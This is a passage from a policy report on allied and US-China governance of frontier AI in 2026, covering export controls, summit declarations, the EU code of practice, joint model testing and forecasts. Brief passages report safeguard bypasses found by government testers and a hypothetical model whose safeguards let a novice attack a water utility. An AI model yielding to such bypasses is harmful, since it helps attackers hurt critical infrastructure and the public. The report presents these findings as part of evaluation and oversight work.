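The allies mostly accepted that a government may restrict a dangerous model, but they objected to being treated as outsiders. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, American and European defenders protect the same banks, software and military networks, and within a week more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts asked Washington to lift the controls. Ball pointed out that the same administration was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China, an inconsistency European ministers had already noticed.

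Washington asked the allies for nothing in return for lifting the controls, and it lifted them after the company, not a foreign government, made concessions. The evidence so far therefore doesn't fully support what Andrea Renda of CEPS, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026), that the order was "inaugurating an era" in which Washington would use American AI as a weapon against its allies. But the order showed that Washington can cut allies off from American models, and officials will know this in future disputes over fines or tariffs.

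The allies also moved more slowly than their complaints implied. The EU had no secure arrangement for using Mythos when Anthropic offered it, and the testing platform that the Commission and ENISA are building is not due until the end of 2026. To earn Washington's trust, an ally must be able to show where the model would run and who could access it.

### Calls for European capacity

French politicians responded by demanding faster support for Mistral. Sandro Gozi, a French member of the European Parliament, had already said in May that Europe could not depend on private companies or on decisions taken elsewhere to understand its own weaknesses.

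The German Marshall Fund's analysis also cites France's domestic intelligence service, which announced in June that it would replace the American company Palantir with a French supplier, and a similar change in Germany. Agencies prepare such contracts for many months, so the order can hardly have caused these changes, though it did make them easier to defend.

None of this gives Europe a substitute for Mythos soon, because Mistral is far behind the American developers. According to the analysis, Europe is likely to move sensitive government data onto its own systems gradually and keep using American technology commercially. A company that wants an alternative to Fable 5 now is more likely to find it in China, whose best models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. The United States can't control access to those models, so an order meant to protect its technological lead may send customers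 to China.

The capacity to test models in Europe is a more realistic goal. The Commission's July plan on cybersecurity and AI calls for stronger evaluation of models and an agreed European procedure for secure access to them. If Law was right about Anthropic's doubts in May, a competent European tester would get models sooner, though it would still need Washington's permission.

### Own-firm rule or rival-directed measure

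The order had features of both a rule for domestic firms and an export control. The government issued it over a suspected defect in an American company's product and lifted it once the company had repaired the defect and accepted more testing. But its legal form was an export control, the government cited China and Russia to justify it, and the ban applied only to foreigners. Americans also lost access to the models because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign.

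The order hurt allies because it mixed a safety recall with a measure against rivals. In an ordinary safety recall, such as the FAA's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, everyone loses the product, and allies can check the evidence and decide for themselves. An ordinary measure against a rival lets allies keep their access. The June order stopped allies from using a product that Washington would have let Americans keep, and on paper it treated Britain the same as China. Even the abandoned diffusion rule, which offended much of Europe, had placed Britain among its most favored partners.

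The June order complicates both positions on what to do first. Supporters of "own firms first" want allied governments to test models together, but under the reading of export law in Lutnick's letter, giving a British or European tester access to an American model is itself an export that Washington can forbid. The department dropped the licence requirement without publicly giving up that reading. A joint testing agreement would therefore need a standing exemption for the testers, or the next emergency could shut them out when their findings would be most useful. Supporters of "rivals first" ask Europeans to give up sales to China in exchange for membership of an American-led technology club, but in June the members found out that Washington could suspend the benefits in an afternoon.

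Congress could remove much of the problem by statute. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". If Congress applied this power to models regardless of their users' nationality, allies would lose access only when Americans did. Every order would then disrupt American voters' access too, which would give an administration a strong reason to keep it short.

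## What governments have agreed on frontier AI so far

The United States and its allies had spent five years signing roadmaps, codes and declarations about AI before the June order, but no agreement required Washington to consult its allies first. Most of these documents only establish shared language. A few have led to shared test methods, but none has led to mutual recognition or equivalent penalties.

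### The Trade and Technology Council and the G7 code

The EU and the United States founded the Trade and Technology Council in June 2021 so that their ministers could meet regularly to discuss chips, export controls, platforms and technical standards. It proved useful in early 2022, when officials who already knew each other from its working groups planned the export controls on Russia.

The EU-US Trade and Technology Council's main work on AI was a joint roadmap of December 2022. The two sides promised to agree on common terms, cooperate on technical standards and track risks in the same way. Expert groups published a glossary of 65 terms in May 2023 and a longer edition in April 2024. The roadmap did not change either side's rules. The EU was still passing the AI Act, while the United States preferred a voluntary framework. Agreeing on definitions could not settle whether a law should apply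 from 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

In April 2024 the ministers also set up a dialogue between the AI Office and the American AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The ministers have not met in that format since. The council existed only as long as they kept meeting, and they stopped after the change of president, although no court had struck the council down and neither side had broken a promise.

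One of the council's ideas, a voluntary code for AI companies, outlasted it. Margrethe Vestager, then a Commission vice-president, proposed the code in May 2023 to cover the years before the AI Act took effect. The G7 took up the idea under Japan's presidency and published the Hiroshima code of conduct on 30 October 2023. It lists eleven things developers of advanced AI should do, such as testing models before release, publishing their limitations, sharing information about incidents and protecting the models from theft.

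At first nobody checked whether companies followed the code. In February 2025 the OECD started collecting answers to a standard questionnaire. About twenty companies published theirs in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and many Japanese firms. The OECD doesn't verify the answers. The reporting continued after the change of government in Washington, which is mildly encouraging, but it takes little more than some staff time from each company.

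### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China have not both signed as blunt a statement about the risk at any later summit.

On the second day, a smaller group without China discussed testing. Ten countries, the EU and most of the leading developers backed a plan for governments to test models before and after release. The plan was not binding, and Politico reported the following April that several of the companies had not yet given the British institute access to models before release. Access improved later in 2024, after the British and American institutes signed a partnership.

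At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made more precise promises. Sixteen developers, including Zhipu AI of China, agreed to publish safety frameworks that define when a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below that level. Ten countries and the EU signed a separate declaration in support and agreed to link their safety institutes.

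About a dozen developers had published such a framework by the spring of 2025, so most of the companies had kept part of their promise. Competition then began to interfere with compliance. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its framework's requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. xAI missed its own deadline for a final framework by about three months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

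OpenAI's clause is an honest description of the prisoner's dilemma. Governments had promised nothing in Seoul that would have made the clause unnecessary.

### Paris and New Delhi

The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, focused less on safety. China, India, France and the EU signed its statement on inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

Britain and the United States objected for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, and warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. Because Britain wanted a more specific text and the United States wanted fewer rules, a single revision could not have satisfied both.

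At the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States, Britain and China all signed the declaration, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations. It was voluntary and dealt mostly with access to AI and its use in development. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He saw no contradiction between that position and signing, and there was none, because the declaration set no binding rules.

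The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, while the language about catastrophic harm gradually disappeared. One would expect this if each host wants many signatories. An American signature on an AI declaration is therefore weak evidence of American agreement on safety.

### What the evaluation network has tested

The institutes met in San Francisco in November 2024 to launch their network. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name and made Britain the coordinator.

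The members' first three joint exercises were mainly about how to test.

1. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. They covered academic knowledge, made-up answers and ability in several languages. Small differences in method changed the scores.
2. Singapore led the second, which checked two open-weight models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English and weakest against deliberate attempts to get around them. AI graders sometimes disagreed with human ones about whether an answer was harmful.
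3. In the third, in 2025, Singapore and Britain led tests of AI agents, which take actions and do not only answer questions. The tasks involved leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The testers concentrated on problems of method, since this kind of test was new.

Test results for AI agents depend heavily on the testing method. If an agent solves a hacking task in 10 percent of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will usually report a failure, while a tester who allows ten has a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Two competent institutes could therefore disagree about whether the same model can do the task. A regulator who wants to rely on a foreign score needs to know how many attempts, how much computing time and what tools the agent had, and the network has begun to address this.

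The exercises have two limits as a basis for a common standard. They used models already on the market, so no company's release depended on the results. The United States helped run the first exercise but was not among the nine members that took part in the second and third.

American testers continued to work with British ones. In late 2024 the two countries' institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British testers could routinely get around Claude's built-in safeguards, and the Americans found that o1 solved 45 percent of a set of public hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model in the comparison. In 2025 both institutes examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The Americans found two new security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. The British reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological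 misuse.

These tests are the best example so far of allied governments acting together on frontier models, and they led to fixes. But companies took part voluntarily, and neither government published a rule for what would happen after a bad result. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British tests, which showed how easily a company can opt out.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has more force than the summit texts because it is backed by a law. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most powerful models.

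A company that accepts the safety chapter writes a framework for managing the risks of its models, sends the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, and normally brings in outside evaluators. It also accepts deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. The AI Act itself requires reports only "without undue delay".

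Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. They had a practical reason to sign, because the Commission said it would judge signatories mainly by whether they followed the code, while other companies would have to prove in another way that they complied with the Act and could expect more questions. Google's Kent Walker still complained that the Act and the code could slow European AI development, that parts of them departed from EU copyright law and that some requirements might expose trade secrets.

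Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, defended the company's refusal to sign by writing that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, calling the copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. Its willingness to accept the safety chapter suggests that a common standard limited to safety would meet less resistance from industry than the AI Act has.

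In April 2025 the Trump administration asked the Commission to drop the code, according to Bloomberg, but most large American developers signed it anyway. They were protecting their European business, much as Bradford would predict. The code is not an agreement between allies, and the AI Office has no duty to share the incident reports it receives with the British or American governments. The AI Office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, although both signed the code.

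### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and the meeting produced a declaration that the French call the "Paris Call". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as background the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments, the G7 meeting at Evian, and two events in September: a UN Security Council session on AI and a call by the leaders of twenty countries.

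The signatories made three commitments, which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) sets out in full.

1. Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It covers misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and also loss of control. Signatories will publish evaluation findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and put them in a shared public repository. The evaluation network can help to make results comparable.
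2. Everyone involved accepts responsibility according to their role. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and build ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use.
3. Signatories will share information and warn each other early about serious incidents. Governments will offer confidential channels to whistleblowers.

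The shutdown promise goes further than the AI Act because it includes models a company uses only internally. Several of the summer's incidents involved models under test, so the wider coverage is a real gain if developers keep the promise.

Other passages are much weaker. Developers support outside evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company can satisfy by continuing what it already does. The signatories recognize the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with warnings between countries, but they have not yet decided to have one. They promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize. In France that means the AI Act, but Canada and Britain have no binding standards for frontier models for the promise to cover. The declaration sets no dates. In *AI firms sign Macron's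 Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought it lacked teeth, and noted that it contains no shared limits on risk.

#### Who signed

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies and the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next morning, the Dutch list had added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and Sakana AI of Japan no longer appeared. The remaining companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia.

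Britain, France and Japan had stayed out of the September call, so for them the Paris text was a step forward. Germany and the Commission, which had both backed that call, are not on the Dutch list. The Commission may have seen little use for a voluntary framework when it had a law to enforce, though that would not explain Germany's absence. The declaration remains open to new signatures.

The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia or xAI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, joined the discussion but left without signing. None of these governments and companies appears to have given a public reason for not signing.

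This is fairly easy in Washington's case. Ten days later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hamper innovation (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). Kratsios had said much the same in New Delhi, but the administration still signed there. The Paris text asks for more, including national oversight and legal accountability for large-scale cross-border damage.

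The absence of Google and Meta is harder to explain. Google signed the EU code, and in September both companies signed the White House's Joint Commitment, which includes independent audits, so they can't object to outside evaluation in principle. They may prefer promises that their own government sponsors, or they may dislike the passage on liability. Meta's absence is less surprising because it also refused the EU code. Google's matters more because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI make the strongest American models, and a shared repository would have a large gap without any one of them.

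### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States has meanwhile held talks with China on AI risk, starting with a meeting of officials in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, as Stan reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

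In September, Trump and Xi agreed on an incident line and regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the talks. The White House called them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called them an AI dialogue. The White House had announced that both sides would adopt Trump's term, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

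Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel needs an agreed threshold for alerts, because the other side will soon ignore a government that reports every odd test result, and a government that reports only disasters will do so too late.

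Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but it is a weak source for such a large claim. The Reuters account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes a narrower pledge that no major military operation should start without human involvement, along with unspecified "other safeguards". The two reports may describe the same pledge. The military pledge extends the 2024 promise from nuclear weapons to other major operations, but neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

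The two countries kept competing. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department again tightened controls on advanced chips, this time including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together."

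The United States has agreed to an AI incident channel with China but, oddly for its allies, has stayed out of the early-warning plan that Britain, France, Japan and Canada signed in Paris. García Herrero's prediction that the United States and China would manage incidents between themselves looks more plausible after Shenzhen than it did in September, though a channel with no known staff or thresholds is hardly enough to do that. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

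### The Dumfries House Principles

Britain's latest contribution is a set of ten principles published on 4 December by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks. They grew out of a meeting in September, when King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland. The principles include that developers should build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans should stay in control (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

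The Straits Times reported in *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) that the principles do not set out a system of regulation. It is also unclear who signed them. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, but Faisal writes in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) that the document has no list of signatories. Britain's AI minister attended the September meeting, but no government has adopted the principles.

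Google and Nvidia helped to draw up these principles less than a month after staying out of the Paris Declaration. They gave up very little by doing so, since the principles can't be enforced. The principles may still be useful to Andy Burnham, who had repeated his call for global action on AI a few days earlier and can now quote the companies' own words to them.

### Signed and applied

| Agreement | Washington's position | What followed | Status in December 2026 |
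|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and Technology Council roadmap, 2022 | Signed | Joint glossary, no ministerial meeting since April 2024 | Lapsed |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Signed | Company reports through the OECD | In use, untested |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Supported | Most published frameworks, some late or with escape clauses | Weakened by competition |
| Evaluation network, 2024 | Member, absent from two exercises | Three early joint exercises on method | In use, untested |
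| EU code of practice, 2025 | Opposed | Companies report to the AI Office | In use, no fine yet |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | Took part, did not sign | No dates set | Too new to judge |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | Agreed | No public details on staff or thresholds | Too new to judge |

Specialists have kept the testing work going through political quarrels, as the competition authorities did after the GE merger. Their task has been easier than the drug inspectors', though, because nobody has yet relied on a foreign institute's result instead of a domestic one. Only the EU code is backed by a regulator that can fine a company for breaking the underlying law.

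The older transatlantic deals usually failed after both governments had signed, when a court, a legislature or an agency refused to carry them out. On frontier AI, the United States has mostly avoided signing agreements. Since 2025 it has declined to sign either Paris text, though it did sign the New Delhi declaration, which required nothing of it. The one binding AI treaty that both sides have signed, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, deals mainly with human rights and how governments use AI. The Biden administration signed it, but the United States has not ratified it.

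American companies have partly filled the gap by signing for themselves, giving European governments promises from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft that they could not get from the White House. But a company can keep such a promise only while its own government allows it. Another letter like June's could stop Anthropic from giving foreign testers the access it promised to support in Paris.

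## How each part of a frontier AI standard would meet the old causes of failure

A frontier AI standard would consist of separate promises, and the allies could keep some while breaking others. Its six main parts would be shared test methods, incident reporting, access to models for outside evaluators, protection of model weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run a copy), a power to delay or halt a release, and fines or liability for foreign companies.

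Four causes of failure recur in the older disputes: court review, enforcement against the other side's companies, industrial advantage, and security controls that Washington imposes alone. The table rates how much each one threatens each part of a frontier AI standard. The ratings are judgments based on the past cases.

| Part | Court review | Enforcement against foreign firms | Industrial advantage | Unilateral security controls | Closest past case |
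|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Low. A method contains no personal data and obliges nobody. | Low. Companies lose nothing until someone acts on a score. | Low. Each side will favor tests its own developers already run. | Medium. Governments may classify tests for cyber and biological weapons. | Drug inspectors' common indicators |
| Incident reporting | Medium. Reports about users contain personal data. | Medium. A company's report can start a case against it. | Low. Reports can reveal trade secrets, but officials can keep those confidential. | Medium. A government may hide an incident that exposes its own weaknesses. | SWIFT bank data |
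| Outside access for evaluation | Low. Testers need the model, not its users' conversations. | Medium. Findings become evidence if the tester's government also issues fines. | Medium. Tests can hold up a release and use scarce computing power. | High. Washington has treated foreign access as an export. | The June 2026 order |
| Protection of weights | Low. Only staff vetting is likely to bring lawsuits. | Low. Developers want to prevent theft anyway. | Medium. Strict rules would weigh most on companies that publish their weights, such as Mistral. | Medium. Washington could cite theft as a reason to keep models out of allied data centers. | EUV machines |
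| Power to delay or halt a release | Medium. A developer can sue, but the ruling would probably come too late. | High. Every order would hit a named company, usually an American one. | High. Competitors win customers during the delay. | High. One government can stop a model everywhere, or only for foreigners. | GE and Honeywell |
| Fines or liability | Medium. Companies appeal large fines, and injured people can sue without any government's consent. | High. Fines based on worldwide turnover bring tariff threats. | Medium. Governments go easy on their own developers. | Low. A fine needs no export licence. | Google's DMA fine |

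Incident reporting and enforcement become riskier in combination. The AI Office receives incident reports and can also fine the companies that write them, so a developer has a reason to report as little as the law allows. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The AI Office has since opened other channels. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a way for companies that build on someone else's model to report problems.

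The FAA found a way around this conflict in 1976. It had NASA, which has no power over pilots, collect confidential reports of near misses, and promised in most cases not to use them for punishment. Allied governments could have companies report near misses to their testing institutes, which can't fine anyone. The AI Act would still require companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

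Private lawsuits bring a risk that neither Washington nor Brussels controls. EU countries are due to apply new product liability rules to software, including AI, from 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. Nobody in Brussels can postpone such a lawsuit to protect a trade deal, as a commissioner can with a fine.

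Both sides have their own interest in protecting model weights, since a stolen American model could reach China at almost no cost. Open-weight models are harder to agree on, because a developer can't guard weights it gives away. Allies would need to decide how dangerous a model must be before they ban publishing its weights. Mistral is far enough behind the leaders that the limit might not affect it for some time, but France defended Mistral in 2023, when the company had little to lose.

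### A release that Brussels wants to delay and Washington doesn't

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Commission's powers are clearest over models already on the European market. So suppose that in spring 2027 a Californian developer is selling a new model to a few hundred European businesses and plans to open it to the public worldwide in June.

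The AI Office appoints a European evaluator to examine the model. She finds that a user with modest skills can get past its safeguards and use it to break into a water utility's control system. She recommends a six-week delay so the developer can train better safeguards. American government testers have seen no reason to wait, and the White House wants the model released before a Chinese competitor's.

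Washington could have prevented this finding. The evaluator can run some tests through the service customers use, but the most informative ones use a version with the safeguards removed. The Commerce Department could tell the developer that giving this version to a foreigner requires a licence, as it did for the whole product in June 2026. The AI Office would then have to rely on documents and a partial test.

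If the full tests go ahead, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" under Article 93 of the AI Act. The developer can offer fixes, which the Commission can make binding. If the talks fail and the evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can issue an order, up to a recall.

The developer will compare the cost of delay with the fine it expects. Suppose it earns €40 billion a year, a quarter of it in Europe, and loses a tenth of its sales during a delay. A six-week delay would cost about €115 million in Europe alone (€10 billion × 6/52 × 0.1) and about €460 million worldwide. The maximum fine is €1.2 billion, but Google's fine in July 2026 was about 0.25 percent of its turnover, and at that rate the developer would pay about €100 million. A developer that expects a fine of this size might wait in Europe to avoid a recall, but would have little reason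 to wait anywhere else.

California could also act, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework. If that framework promises to hold back a model with this ability and the developer releases it anyway, the state's attorney general can sue, even if the White House objects. The penalty is trivial next to the other sums, but the case would make it much harder to describe the delay as a European attack on American industry. The federal task force set up to challenge state AI laws might then sue to block SB 53.

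No federal law forbids the developer to comply with the AI Act, so Washington would threaten trade retaliation. Trump promised an investigation the day after the Google fine in July, so a threat over the model could come before the Commission had signed its order. Judging by the French precedent, a Section 301 tariff would take about a year, long after the six weeks had ended. The administration has quicker options, such as withholding steel concessions or suspending joint work between testing institutes, as it reportedly did with Britain in December 2025.

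The Commission's trade and technology officials would probably disagree about how to respond, as they did over Google's fine in 2025. The developer could offer a compromise by switching off the model's hacking functions for new European customers and releasing the rest on time. The Commission would make that promise binding, and Washington would say it had prevented a ban. This outcome looks the most likely, and it resembles the conditions the Commission put on Boeing's merger more than its prohibition of GE's.

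Going to court would help the developer very little. It would have just over two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul an order, and could also ask the court to suspend the order until it rules. Judges rarely suspend a decision over lost sales, because money can compensate for them. A full ruling could take years, as it did for Google's Android fine.

But a delay in Europe alone would do little about the danger the evaluator found. When EASA grounded the 737 MAX, the aircraft stopped flying over Europe, but an attacker with an American account could still use the model against a Dutch water utility. Brussels can reduce some risks by itself, such as European hospitals relying on a faulty model. For cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, it needs the developer or Washington to hold the model back everywhere. All three frontier bills in Congress would create a federal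 regulator with power to block models, which could at least act on the European findings.

Brussels would therefore do better to show American testers its evidence before announcing anything. It could also choose a narrow reason for the delay. After its tour with American state legislators, the German Marshall Fund said the two sides were closest on children's safety and on "redlines" such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Calcara and Meyers think a grand transatlantic bargain on AI is "unfeasible now", but they recommend that officials plan together for particular scenarios, and a contested release would be a good one to include.

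### What could break the analogy

#### Speed

Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between 9 June and 9 November 2026, about one every eleven weeks. At that pace, a six-week delay takes up more than half the time a model would be the company's best. Pressure from competitors grows, and court review matters less because a model will usually be obsolete before judges rule on it.

Rapid change in AI also makes shared test methods harder to keep up to date, whereas drug factories changed slowly while the FDA learned to trust European inspectors. InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said in October that some models have become so powerful that they are increasingly difficult to evaluate. Uuk notes that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor. An allied test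 that took two years to negotiate might measure very little by the time everyone adopted it.

#### A small number of developers

Safe Harbor covered more than 4,000 companies, but Epoch AI counted only twelve developers above the EU's threshold. Regulators can know all of them, and so few companies could agree on a common practice without waiting for a treaty. They would need official help, because competitors who agree among themselves to delay products risk breaking antitrust law on both sides of the Atlantic. In September, von der Leyen invited the developers to talks that are meant to cover how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*).

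The small number of companies also has drawbacks. Each enforcement case involves a company that its government considers strategic. And if one large developer refuses to take part, the others have a reason to relax their own promises, as OpenAI's framework already allows.

#### A serious accident

An accident could persuade governments to accept rules that they now refuse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert surveyed gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, the experts' median forecasts gave a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives, very roughly, a 31 percent chance of such an event by 2035 and 16 percent by 2031.

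More than 70 percent of foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, thought a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent, according to Brandt and Segal in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Only 9 percent expected minimal consequences. Their second article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, calls an accident the "most likely trigger for change". That overstates the result, because the survey asked how much each event would matter if it happened, and a binding treaty also scored above 70 percent.

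The older agreements are less encouraging about the first few weeks. China and then Europe grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, and Washington acted alone on Fable 5. Within four months, the break-ins of summer 2026 led to the September call, the Paris Declaration and the White House commitment, but not to a common duty. The response would also depend on who the victims were. After an American disaster, Congress would probably legislate quickly and use American procedures, while a disaster in Europe would more likely lead to fines and lawsuits against an American company.

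#### China as a party to the rules

China could join a frontier AI safety standard, whereas Moscow could hardly have joined CoCom, which existed to keep goods from the Soviet Union. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's CISS, states that Trump and Xi agreed in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent said the same month that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. China has also published its own framework for frontier risks.

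Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent information requests to some Chinese companies, which helps it answer the charge that it singles out Americans.

If Beijing held its companies to similar tests, an ally would lose less to China by testing its own, and this loss makes the common standard unstable in the two-government game. But verifying an agreement with China would be much harder than verifying one between allies, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes efforts toward such an agreement as "still in very early stages". It notes that companies have published conditions a model must meet before release, but a treaty limiting development would also need to define what evidence is enough to lift the limits. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in Davos in January that they favored a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement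 was feasible.

A deal between Washington and Beijing could also leave the allies with rules they had no part in writing, as happened to Europeans with rare earths in 2025.

### What forecasters expect

Three groups of forecasts from the spring of 2026 bear on an international standard. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about government restrictions on releases as well as accidents. The forecasting site Metaculus collects estimates from volunteers. Its page *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?* shows several related questions as they stood on 4 June. The CFR survey asked respondents to place AI governance in 2035 on a scale from fully fragmented to fully coherent.

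| Question | Asked | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the US, UK or EU restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds? | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 |
| Will a new AI safety organization with at least three G7 members form before 2029? | 4 June 2026 | 90 forecasters, Metaculus | 49% |
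| Will there be an international oversight agency for transformative AI before 2030? | 4 June 2026 | 87 forecasters, Metaculus | 47% |
| Will the US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development? | 4 June 2026 | 31 forecasters, Metaculus | 12% before 2030, 36% before 2035, 45% before 2040 |
| Will the US and China sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence before 2030? | 4 June 2026 | 110 forecasters, Metaculus | 5% |
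| How coherent will international AI governance be in 2035, from 0 to 100? | 30 April to 16 June 2026 | 362 responses, Brandt and Segal | Median 29, with more than 80% of answers below 50 |

Forecasters think a government is fairly likely to stop a release and a binding treaty is unlikely to come first. In the worked example, Brussels or Washington would then be acting alone. Panelists who expected an early restriction named the EU's powers under Article 93 as the earliest plausible trigger. The June order came two days after the survey closed, and the institute did not count it because both models were already public.

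New organizations look much easier to create than binding rules. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. The EU has also backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), although Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax". Chatham House argues that most international institutions lack the power to constrain states and companies, and that the UN's need for consensus could reduce any AI deal to the least its members will accept.

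Few people answered some of the Metaculus questions. In July 2025, Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty* (2024) showed a 19 percent chance of a treaty before 2030, 30 percent before 2035 and 40 percent before 2040. Forecasters have become more doubtful about the next few years and more hopeful about the 2030s, but with 31 people, a few new answers could explain the change. All these forecasts predate the two Trump-Xi meetings in the autumn.

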